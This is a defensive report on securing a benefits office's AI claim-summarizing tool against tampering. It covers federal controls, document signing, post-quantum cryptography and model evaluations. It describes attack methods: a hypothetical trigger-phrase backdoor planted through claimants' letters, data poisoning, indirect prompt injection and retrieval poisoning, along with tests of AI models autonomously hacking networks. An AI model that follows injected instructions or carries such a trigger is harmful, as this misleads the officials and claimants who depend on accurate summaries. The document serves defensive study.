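The total number of claims affected by tampering depends on how many it reaches each day and how long it goes undetected. A crude change to the standing instructions affects 160 claims a day, but officials might notice the odd summaries within a week, after about 800 claims. An altered manual passage affects only 48 claims a day, but it could affect 3,000 if nothing looked wrong until a quarterly review.

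For the example office, a reasonable first ranking would be:

1. The policy manual and its copy in the search index. Several people can edit them, and a plausible false rule gives an official no reason to object.
2. The standing instructions, which reach every claim but which fewer people can edit.
3. The stored hashes, keys and logs, because someone who controls them can hide changes elsewhere.
4. The summary on its way to the official, where a fault in the connecting software could affect many claims.
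5. The model file and training data. The reach is total and discovery is hard, but producing one chosen effect takes more skill than editing a sentence.
6. Stored claim documents and their extracted text, and the saved summaries.
7. Documents before they arrive, which are the easiest to alter but usually affect one claim each.

Such a ranking can mislead, particularly when an office calculates a score from it. Suppose staff rate each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying, and multiply the ratings. A claimant's letter might get 1 for reach, 5 for ease and 5 for difficulty of discovery, for a score of 25. The model file might get 5, 1 and 5, which also gives 25. The scores are equal even though tampering with letters is a frequent, small problem and tampering with the model file is a rare, enormous one.

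The list also ranks single changes without accounting for how many people might attempt them. All 40,000 claimants have a reason to want approval. If 1 in 100 altered a document, tampering at the point ranked last would affect 400 claims. Someone who wants to harm one particular claimant also doesn't need a change that reaches many claims.

Discovery is the hardest factor to estimate, because an office's record of past incidents contains only the tampering that somebody found. The office can get a better estimate by planting test changes. It should also redo the ranking after it adds a control, since a person who can no longer edit the manual may turn to the search index.

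### Controls for each point

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the federal catalog of security and privacy controls. The letters in a control's code identify its family, such as SI for system and information integrity or AU for audit. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which strengthens or narrows the basic control. Ten entries apply most directly to tampering with AI inputs and outputs.

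| Control | What it asks for | What it protects in the example | What it leaves open for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Check for unauthorized changes and act on them | Manual, index, extracted text, standing instructions, model file | A document that was false on arrival passes. The agency also chooses what to check and may name only software |
| SI-10, information input validation | Check that inputs have a valid form and content | Intake forms and uploads | "Six hours" is as valid as "two hours" in a doctor's letter |
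| SI-10(5), trusted sources and approved formats | Accept inputs only from listed sources and in listed formats | Record feeds and the collections the tool searches | The office must accept claimants' own evidence, and a trusted clinic can send an altered note |
| SI-15, information output filtering | Check that outputs match what the agency expects | The summary before the official sees it | A wrong summary can look exactly like a right one |
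| SC-8, transmission confidentiality and integrity | Protect data from reading or change while it travels | Links between clinic, office, vendor and case system | Changes made before sending or after arrival |
| SC-23, session authenticity | Make sure each end of a connection is genuine and nobody has taken it over | The connection between the case system and the AI service | Which model answered, or whether the vendor swapped it |
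| SC-28, protection of information at rest | Protect stored data from reading or change | Claim files, manual, index and saved summaries | Changes by an account that has permission to edit |
| SR-4, provenance | Record where systems, parts and data came from and what changed | Model file, training data and vendor's reference library | A developer may not disclose its training data, and a complete history can belong to a false document |
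| AU-9, protection of audit information | Keep people from altering or deleting logs | The record of what the model read and returned | Anything the system never logged |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep evidence of who took an action, so that they can't credibly deny it | Edits to the manual and instructions, and the official's approval | With a stolen account, the evidence identifies the wrong person |

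NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems rated low, moderate or high. The moderate baseline includes SI-7, SI-10, SC-8, SC-23, SC-28 and AU-9. It leaves out AU-10, which appears only in the high baseline, and SI-10(5), SI-15 and SR-4, which appear in none. An office that adopts the moderate baseline will therefore have no requirement to restrict its sources, check the content of outputs or trace where a model came from unless it adds those controls itself.

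A high rating for integrity alone makes the whole system high-impact and brings in the high baseline, including many controls that have little to do with tampering. Some managers will be tempted to choose moderate for that reason. If the harm really is borderline, a moderate system with AU-10, SI-15, SR-4 and SI-10(5) added would probably protect the summaries better than a high one that nobody had adapted for AI.

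SI-7 lets an agency specify which information it will check, so an office could comply by checking only its operating system. A useful entry in the security plan would name the policy manual, the search index, the standing instructions and the model file, and require a check of each before the tool uses it. No control can establish whether the contents of claimants' letters are true, so for those the office has to rely more on comparing documents with each other and with their source.

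### NIST's unfinished overlay for AI

NIST has been developing a series of overlays that would adapt the catalog to AI. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance for a particular kind of system and set values the catalog leaves blank. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026 and is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), following the executive order on naming.

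The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data. The outline maps the attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalog, identifies the controls an organization should already have, and then tailors controls to the use case.

For the middle step, NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate rating and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST said it would revisit this assumption after feedback. The assumption is a reasonable way to keep an overlay short, but it makes the overlay a poor guide to whether an agency's basic protections work. An office that rated integrity high would need to add the rest of the high baseline itself.

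The outline has two use cases, each with one version for a model hosted on the organization's premises and another for a model hosted by a third party. In one use case, a model reads sensor data to predict equipment failures and order maintenance. In the other, a model scans job applicants' resumes, predicts their success and does the initial screening. Hiring is the closer match to disability claims because, in both, the people with a stake in the result supply the documents. But a tool that writes summaries is generative AI, which NIST has left for another volume.

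NIST planned five volumes:

- IR 8605, an overview and explanation of the method
- IR 8605A, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- IR 8605B, on adapting and using generative AI
- IR 8605C, on controls for AI developers
- IR 8605D, on AI agents, which take actions with limited supervision, working singly or together

The first two were due as public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30, and the whole series was due to be final in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST appears to have missed the first date. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on October 20, but the newest overlay text there is still the January outline.

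The outline has tailored text for only 11 controls: AC-6, CM-2, CM-4, RA-5, SA-11(2), SA-15(1), SA-15(8), SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-3(8) and SI-4(2). None of the ten controls in the table above is among them. The outline lists seven of those ten by name only, as candidates (SI-7, SI-10, SI-10(5), SI-15, SC-23, SC-28 and SR-4), and omits SC-8, AU-9 and AU-10. Omitting SC-8 and AU-9 makes sense if the moderate baseline already supplies them, but AU-10 isn't in that baseline, so an office that followed both the outline and the baseline would still lack it.

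Some of the tailored text is already useful. Under AC-6, on least privilege, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. An office that did this could tell from its logs which process had edited a passage. CM-2 extends the record of a system's approved configuration to data pipelines and model settings, which would naturally include the standing instructions. Under CM-4, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behavior, so staff should analyze the effect of each one.

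The text for SI-3(8) is less convincing for a summarizing tool. It recommends checking inputs for system-level commands, much as security software looks for database commands hidden in a web form. Software can recognize database commands by their strict grammar, but an instruction to a language model can be an ordinary English sentence.

The overlays will be optional even when final. NIST has told organizations they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. An agency can use the outline as a checklist today, and it shouldn't wait for the generative volume before protecting a tool that already informs decisions.

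### Whether to assume an intruder is already inside

The choice of controls also depends on whether the office plans for an intruder with access to its network. If it does, a login screen and an encrypted connection aren't enough, because the intruder has already bypassed both.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recently published evidence for making that assumption. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help, even though AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The network in an earlier test, which a model first completed in April, was small and weakly defended.

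*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 percent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed more than three quarters of the time on the same network. How far the result applies to a federal office depends on the test conditions.

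Several of those conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defenses but no security team monitoring and responding, so the test can't show whether defenders would have caught the models. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what an attacker can do after gaining a foothold than about breaking in from outside.

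Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the systems lacked the latest software updates and that AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more to search through but also more mistakes to exploit. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of one part of the network. AISI didn't ask them to alter a record unnoticed, which tampering with a disability claim would require.

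The disabled safeguards may offer only temporary reassurance, because attackers can try to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability in 2025 and that the gap later narrowed, though it cautioned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps in ability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

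Reports of actual attacks are less dramatic. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that vendors were finding and fixing far more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes models from four companies that reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. That supports the skeptical security chief who would spend the next dollar on passwords. Still, attack counts are a weak guide to how often records are quietly changed, because they leave out tampering that nobody noticed.

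Employees and contractors are already inside, which is a better reason for the office to plan for an insider. Controls that stop one of them from changing the manual unnoticed will also work against an intruder who has stolen an ordinary account. The AISI result matters because it suggests that an intruder may become an administrator, with more power than almost any employee. An administrator over the whole network could change a manual passage, replace its stored hash and delete the log entry, and the office would not notice even with SI-7 and AU-9 in place.

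The assumption therefore affects where the office keeps its evidence more than how many controls it buys. No single account, including an administrator's, should be able to change both a piece of data and the record that would reveal the change. The office can put the hashes and logs on a separate system with different administrators and require two people to approve edits to the manual or the standing instructions. Two-person approval is practical for the manual and instructions because they change far less often than the million claim documents, for which it would be unworkable.

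## Detecting altered data before the AI system uses it

Once the model reads an altered document, the change may already be in the summary. The disability office therefore needs to check each document when it arrives and again just before the model reads it, and to limit who can edit it in between.

### The checks in order

The office first authenticates the source, which means establishing who sent the document. If a clinic digitally signs its records, the office checks the signature with the clinic's public key. The office gets that key from a certificate, in which a trusted organization vouches that the key belongs to the clinic. Policy staff can sign each new edition of the manual the same way, and a developer can sign its model file.

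Many documents will arrive unsigned. The office may know only which account uploaded a claimant's letter, or the return address on an envelope. It has to accept these documents anyway, but it should record how it identified each sender so that staff can tell a signed clinic record from a letter that anyone could have mailed.

The next step is to protect data in transit. Most online services use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts a connection and lets the receiving computer reject any message altered on the way. OMB memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), gives civilian agencies until January 2, 2030, to support TLS 1.3 or a successor.

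TLS protects one connection at a time. If the clinic uses a company that forwards medical records, the company decrypts the note and sends it on over a second connection. Someone at the company could change the note before forwarding it, and TLS wouldn't detect the change on either connection. Checking the clinic's signature would reveal the change, because the signature stays with the note the whole way.

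At intake, the office's software hashes the file before any other program converts or cleans it. The software adds the hash to a manifest, which is a list of the documents received with the details needed to check each one, and signs the entry. The signing key should be in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who took over the intake server couldn't copy the key, but could make the device sign false entries. The office can look for false entries by comparing the number of signatures each day with the number of documents received.

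The office then stores the file where only the intake software can add documents and no ordinary account can overwrite them. A corrected document becomes a new entry beside the old one. The AI tool needs only read permission. NSA recommends a signed, append-only database where feasible, though it recognizes that organizations sometimes need to delete old material.

Finally, just before the model reads the document, a program hashes it again, compares the result with the manifest and checks the manifest's signature. The program should give the model the copy it checked. If it reopens the stored file instead, someone could have swapped the file after the check. Without this last check, the office would know only that the document was intact when it arrived, perhaps months earlier.

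### One document through intake

Suppose the clinic sends a form with the line "Stand: 2 hours in an 8-hour day". The intake software might record the entry below, which uses an invented, shortened hash. A real hash from SHA-256, a widely used federal standard, has 64 characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Claim 30718, document 14 |
| Version | 1 |
| Source | Lakeside Clinic, valid signature |
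| Time received | March 3, 2026, 10:42:07 a.m. |
| Hash | 7c1e...52d4 |
| Signer | Intake service, key 6 |
| Signature | Covers every field above |

The hash alone would miss some tampering that the other fields can expose. Someone could move a genuine form into another claimant's file. The form's hash would still match, but its claim number would not. Someone could also replace the current policy manual with last year's edition. The old edition has a valid signature, so the program must check that the manual is current as well as genuine.

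The office can also use the manifest to detect deletions. If someone removes document 14 from the store or the search index, every remaining document will still pass its own check. The office can find the gap only by comparing the store and the index with the full manifest, which it could do every night.

Two weeks after intake, someone using a contractor's account changes the "2" on the stored form to a "6". Changing even one character produces a different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "2" alone begins with d4735e3a, while the hash of "6" begins with e7f6c011. When the program hashes the altered form, the result no longer matches the 7c1e...52d4 in the manifest, so the check fails. The program can detect the change without interpreting the form or identifying which character changed.

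The system's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. If it left out the failed document and summarized the other 24, an attacker could get the physician's form ignored just by damaging it. A safer system stops the summary for that claim, keeps the altered copy as evidence, alerts the security staff and tells the official which document failed. Staff can then find a backup copy that matches the original hash and release the claim.

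Stopping can also leave claims without a summary. If the failed item is the manual passage that the tool uses for 30 percent of claims, this will affect 48 claims a day. An intruder could halt the whole tool by damaging thousands of files. The office should keep a verified spare copy of the manual, and officials should be able to decide claims from the original documents when the tool is down.

### Ordinary processing that breaks a signature

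A digital signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, so verification fails after any change, including an authorized one. This is a problem for AI tools because they rarely read a document in the form it arrived in.

If a clerk prints a signed form and scans it, the scan is a new file that the clinic never signed. Text recognition also creates a new file when it converts an image of a page into characters. Redaction removes information on purpose, such as another patient's name, but it makes a signature check fail just as tampering would. Converting a file to a new format can change its data even when the page looks identical on screen.

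An office should make a signed record of each transformation, because if it stops checking after the first conversion, anyone could edit the extracted text without detection. The record contains the hashes of the input and output files, the time, and the person or program that made the change. For a program, it should also include the version and settings.

| Step | Hash before | Hash after | Signer |
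|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | None | 7c1e | Intake service |
| Remove another patient's name | 7c1e | 19fa | Records clerk |
| Recognize the text | 19fa | b360 | Text recognition program, version 4.2 |
| Cut out the passage on standing | b360 | 5d08 | Indexing program, version 2.0 |

When the tool retrieves the passage on standing, the checking program starts with the hash 5d08 and follows the records back to 7c1e, the hash of the form the clinic signed. If someone has edited the passage, its new hash matches no record and the check fails. The office keeps the original form, so an investigator can compare it with every later version.

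NSA similarly recommends that each lasting change to stored AI data produce a new entry that documents the change, and that the person who revises the data sign the revision. NSA's examples are resized, cropped and flipped images, but the method works equally well for claim documents.

These records also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, software that re-saved files in a new format could cause four failed checks every working day. If the office authorizes the conversion and the software signs a record of it, the new file passes the check.

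However, the record shows only that an approved program produced this text from that page. If the program misreads "2" as "7", it will sign the mistake. If someone has tampered with the program, it could sign thousands of false conversions. The office can run a second text recognition program from another developer and have a clerk check any page where the two disagree about a number, date or name. It can also repeat a sample of conversions and compare the text. Comparing the hashes of whole files would be less useful, because many formats store the time of saving, so files with identical text may have different hashes.

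### The 2025 joint guidance

NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance contains ten practices.

| Practice | How the disability office could apply it |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Record where each document came from and what happened to it |
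| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Compare hashes on arrival and before use |
| 3. Sign data and its revisions | Have whoever edits the manual sign the new version |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Convert documents in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Protect summaries at the same level as the claim files |
| 6. Encrypt data | Encrypt files in storage, in transit and during processing |
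| 7. Store data securely | Buy storage whose encryption components meet the federal standard FIPS 140-3 |
| 8. Use techniques that preserve privacy | Mask names before using claim files for training |
| 9. Delete data securely | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them |
| 10. Keep assessing risk | Repeat the assessment as systems and threats change |

The first three practices are the most useful for detecting tampering. Encryption, masking and secure deletion mainly keep information secret, so an office could follow much of this list and still miss an altered note.

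The guidance covers three risk areas. The first is the data supply chain, which includes data that was bad when an organization received it and data that someone changed afterwards. The second is maliciously modified data, including poisoned training data. The third is data drift, in which the data a deployed system receives gradually stops resembling its training data.

NSA's advice is more detailed for training than for operation. It advises organizations to track the provenance of data used for both, and to monitor the inputs and outputs of a working system. But it recommends digital signatures specifically for datasets used in training, fine-tuning and other processes that change the model. It also recommends checking a database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run and auditing the database if the check fails. It gives no similar instruction to check a policy manual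 each time a tool retrieves a passage from it.

An office that followed the wording closely could therefore sign its training data and leave the manual unsigned. That would be a mistake for a tool that depends on retrieval, because an altered passage can affect the next claim without anyone retraining the model. The office should apply NSA's rule for training runs to every retrieval.

NSA's advice on telling drift from an attack is also less helpful for this office. NSA considers slow changes in a system's performance more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But one of its own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometers, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could make changes slowly. Comparing hashes answers part of the question more clearly. If a document still matches what the clinic sent, nobody changed it at the office, and the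 staff can ask the clinic what happened.

### Training on the agency's own records

Most of the advice on data poisoning matters only if an agency trains or fine-tunes a model, not if it only retrieves documents. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The disability office, for example, might fine-tune its tool on several thousand old claim files and the summaries officials wrote for them.

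Early work focused on datasets gathered from the web. NSA describes 2023 research into two cheap attacks. In one, an attacker buys expired web domains that a dataset still links to and replaces their contents. This could cost as little as $60. In the other, an attacker edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, and could poison up to 6.5 percent of the snapshot. An office that trains only on its own claim files avoids both attacks, but those files contain documents that outsiders wrote.

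Later research suggests that poisoning takes surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the researchers tested whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish.

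One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the total in fine-tuning existing models.

This result weakens a recommendation NSA made five months earlier, which was to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there were few of them. If an attack needs about the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is, adding clean data is a poor defense.

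The attack in the study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to produce and easy to notice. The experiments don't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to recommend approval for certain claimants. The researchers also controlled the whole text of each poisoned document, whereas a claimant controls a letter but not the summary that an official later writes about it.

A firm that represents many claimants might get around that last obstacle by putting an unusual phrase only in letters for claims that were almost certain to succeed. A model trained on those files might learn to associate the phrase with approval, and the firm could then use it in weak claims. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a benefits system, but 250 letters would be only 1 in 4,000 of the documents the office receives in a year.

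Hashes and signatures wouldn't flag the firm's letters, because the letters would be genuine and unaltered. They would detect edits that an employee or contractor made to old summaries before training, if the office had signed the summaries when officials wrote them. To defend against the firm, the office could limit the number of training documents from any one source, which makes more sense than limiting the percentage, given the study's findings. The office could also remove outsiders' documents from the training set, or use retrieval instead of fine-tuning.

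### Which signature algorithms to use

The office needs a signature algorithm that will remain secure for as long as its records matter. Civilian agencies can currently choose older algorithms, mainly RSA and ECDSA, or two newer ones that resist attacks by quantum computers. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can. No known quantum computer is powerful enough to break RSA or ECDSA yet, but Vought warns that one could exist within the coming decade.

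| Algorithm | Federal standard | Designed to resist quantum computers | Size of one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | FIPS 186-5 | No | 384 bytes with a 3,072-bit key |
| ECDSA | FIPS 186-5 | No | Smaller than RSA |
| ML-DSA | FIPS 204 | Yes | 2,420 to 4,595 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | FIPS 205 | Yes | Up to tens of kilobytes |

The RSA and ML-DSA sizes come from slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026). Vought gives a lower figure for ML-DSA, about 1 to 2 kilobytes, so storage estimates should use NIST's numbers.

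#### Why old records are at risk

A quantum computer would threaten signatures that the office has already made. Suppose the office signs the physician's form with RSA in 2026, and someone obtains a powerful quantum computer in 2036. That person could work out the office's secret key from its public key, change "2" to "6" on the form, and produce a valid signature dated 2026. An appeals body comparing the two versions couldn't tell from the signatures which one was real.

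Disability records can matter for decades, so the office should start with a quantum-resistant algorithm if its products support one. For records that already have RSA or ECDSA signatures, it can sign the old manifests again with a newer algorithm while the old signatures are still reliable, so that a forger would have to break the new signature too. The office doesn't have to process every document again, because each manifest contains the documents' hashes.

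#### The federal deadlines

The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives agencies until December 31, 2031 to use quantum-resistant signatures on their most valuable and high-impact systems. The deadline for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret encryption key, is a year earlier.

"High impact" here refers to the system's security rating, which is separate from OMB's category of high-impact AI. If the disability office rates the integrity of its policy manual as high, its system will have to meet the 2031 deadline. With a moderate rating, the office might have until 2035, unless the agency prioritizes the system for another reason, such as highly sensitive data.

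NIST's schedule in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms, including ECDSA, after 2030. This generally means that agencies can still use them but must accept a known risk. Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the deprecation applies to all approved key sizes, so an office can't postpone the date by choosing a longer RSA key.

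Agencies had to submit a migration plan to OMB by October 22, 2026. The disability office should check that its agency's plan includes the keys that sign AI manifests, which are easy to overlook in a new system. Progress has been slow. Geller (2026), in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*, reported in October that auditors had warned that sensitive data remained exposed to future attacks.

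#### The warnings of December 2026

On December 2, NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet switch.

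On December 3, NIST (2026) advised all organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned switch, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It had assessed recent research by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also plans to release a schedule that retires the older algorithms sooner, so the 2030 date may change.

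None of the agencies has named the affected algorithms. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. If he is right, ECDSA signatures that use those curves could be at risk long before a quantum computer can break them. But former NSA official Rob Joyce thinks people are reading too much into the warnings.

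The newer algorithms carry some uncertainty too. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by NSA's announcement because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published research on problems of this kind on November 30. Matishak and Martin quote the company as finding no practical consequences for current security systems but lower "long-term confidence in structured lattices". SLH-DSA relies on hashes instead of lattices, but its signatures are larger and take longer to make.

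The disability office could sensibly use both, signing each document's manifest entry with ML-DSA at intake and the complete manifest with SLH-DSA at the end of the day. If researchers later broke ML-DSA, the daily signature would still protect the older entries. A million ML-DSA signatures a year, at 2,420 bytes each, would take up about 2.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The year's 250 SLH-DSA signatures would need about 12 megabytes, even at 50 kilobytes each.

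Vought also permits hybrid signatures, which combine an older algorithm with a quantum-resistant one and are valid only if both signatures pass. He warns that hybrids add complexity and take a lot of resources. Either way, the office should be able to switch algorithms by changing a setting, without rewriting the software. It also needs products with federally validated cryptographic components, and the June executive order directs NIST to speed up those validations.

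### What a valid signature cannot show

The Government Publishing Office signed the official file of that executive order, and the file carries the same assurance against alteration as the office's copy of M-25-21. A reader who checks the signature can be confident that the text is what the office released. The signature doesn't show whether the order's predictions about quantum computers are right, or whether the text already contained mistakes when the office released it.

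The clinic's signature likewise shows where the physician's form came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the physician examined the claimant or that the claimant can stand for two hours. A form forged with the clinic's stolen key will also pass, at least until the clinic cancels its certificate and the office checks for the cancellation.

Comparing the form with a therapist's letter or a second physician's report can expose some false statements, but this requires judging the evidence. A genuine, correctly signed letter that contains an instruction aimed at the model will pass every check described here.

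## Guarding against genuine documents that mislead the AI system

Suppose a claimant's representative uploads a genuine letter to the disability office. It passes every integrity check because nobody has altered it. But the representative wrote it to get a more favorable summary from the AI tool than the rest of the file supports.

A document can mislead an AI tool with an instruction that the model follows, an attack called indirect prompt injection. It can also contain a false passage written so that the tool's search finds it and the model repeats it as fact. Planting such passages in a collection the tool searches is called retrieval poisoning. A scan or photograph can also contain small changes that a person would overlook but that make the software misread it.

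An office has to deal with instructions and false passages in documents separately. A model that ignored every instruction in a claimant's letter would still repeat a false passage, because the passage isn't an instruction.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it as if a programmer had written it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the database language SQL. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's NCSC, David C warns that many security professionals wrongly expect the same kind of fix to work for language models.

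A language model has no separate place for data. The standing instructions and the claimant's letter go into the same prompt, which the software splits into tokens, or short pieces of text. The model writes the summary by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. The software can add markers that show where the letter begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. Developers can train a model to give less weight to whatever follows a certain marker, but the model will only tend to do so, whereas the database follows a fixed rule.

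The tool also can't ignore what the letter says, because its job is to summarize it. A statement like "I can't stand for more than two hours" should affect the summary, but an instruction like "describe this claim as well supported" should not. Many honest sentences fall between the two. For example, a claimant might write "please disregard my earlier form" because the earlier form had a mistake.

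### How often attacks succeed

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) contains early demonstrations of indirect prompt injection against applications built for the study and real systems such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. It showed that an attacker could affect a system's users remotely by placing text where the system would retrieve it.

Researchers then built standard tests from fixed, prewritten attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that those attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025. But real attackers can change their approach when one attempt fails. The paper describes a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which a language model kept rewriting the attacks, and their success rate against twelve published defenses rose from nearly zero to over 90 percent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes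 a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defenses tested.

#### The November 2026 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more recent models. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools to carry out a user's request, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker could insert text into the last tool result the model received. An attack succeeded if the model then took an unrelated action, such as logging someone's blood pressure, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions because a model might refuse a dangerous one after recognizing the danger. They wanted to know whether the model would ignore an instruction that did not belong in the tool result.

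The attacker was a team of sixteen AI agents that shared notes on what had worked and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario in total. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
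| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, and they did badly despite scoring well on general tests of ability. An agency that picks a model for its price and general test scores could therefore end up with one that almost any persistent attacker can steer. With only 100 scenarios, the 66 percent figure for Gemini 4 Argon could easily be off by nine points in either direction, but its gap from the open-weight models is far too large to be due to chance.

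The attacker's ability also made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker ran on one of three weaker Gemini models, but it failed in 13 percent of scenarios when the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. An unchanged model that looks safe today may therefore look much weaker when a better attacking model comes out.

These results are worse than an office should expect, partly because the researchers had turned off the defenses that Google normally runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defenses on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. A claimant also can't make 320 attempts on the office's live tool, because the tool reads each letter once and the claimant sees only the decision, perhaps months later. But anyone who can buy access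 to the same model can practice on it privately before sending the letter.

In another way, the test may be too easy on the models, because it counted an attack as a failure unless the model took the exact action. The disability office has to worry about a summary that leans slightly toward approval, which involves no unusual action and would be much harder to score. Kurakin and colleagues mention a closer parallel, in which researchers put instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be favorable.

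#### What the laboratories report

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a report of the developer's test results, showed that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

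The safeguards helped, but the setting mattered more. An agency should therefore ask a vendor for results from a setting like its own, with the number of attempts stated. The success rate for a single attempt is of little use in judging the risk from a firm that files hundreds of claims a year, because each claim is another chance to mislead the system.

Later models did better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attack succeeded against that model 0.1 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero after 100 attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran that test with AISI across 19 scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test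 of indirect prompt injection. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. That weakness is relevant to an office that might receive a letter from someone claiming to speak for a supervisor.

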